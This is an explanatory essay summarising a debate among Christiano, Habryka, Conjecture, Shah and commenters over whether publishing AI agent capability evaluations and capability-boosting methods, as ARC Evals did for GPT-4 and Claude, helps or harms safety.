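In 2023, Christiano urged ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, to publish more about what AI agents could and couldn't do. He made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing this information were five to ten times as large as the harm from speeding up AI. Developers who underestimate their systems are likely to take too few precautions, and governments need evidence before they act. He expected the information to change outsiders' views more than those of the people pushing AI forward fastest, who already have a good sense of what their models can do.

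Habryka also thought sharing information about capabilities was probably good overall, but he disagreed with Christiano's claim that better agents would make AI safer. Christiano hoped agents would work in steps people could understand, but Habryka expected developers to train them on long, complicated tasks, which would make their reasoning harder to check.

Conjecture objected that finding unused abilities in a model is the same as discovering new ones. Once people know about a method, developers can build it into their next models, and nobody can reliably predict which combination will be dangerous. Developers also have strong financial reasons to believe that advancing AI is good for safety, so Conjecture wanted overwhelming evidence before anyone deliberately advanced it. Shah replied that he had not felt this pressure at the two places he had worked, and he thought many safety researchers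 felt the opposite pressure, from colleagues who disapproved of advancing AI.

The case for revealing a method depends on whether others would soon find it and what they would do next. One commenter imagined a button that makes half the remaining research happen at once, followed by a pause long enough that powerful AI still arrives on its original date. Pressing it would give people years to study advanced systems. But if one unused method were all that today's models lacked to become dangerous, publishing it would clearly be a mistake.

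A test result usually helps competitors less than a working method does. When ARC Evals published its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude, it left out transcripts and details of how its agents worked. One commenter worried that labs might still compete for the highest score, and suggested publishing only the best result on each task without naming the model. ARC Evals had done something similar by reporting how many of the agents completed each task.
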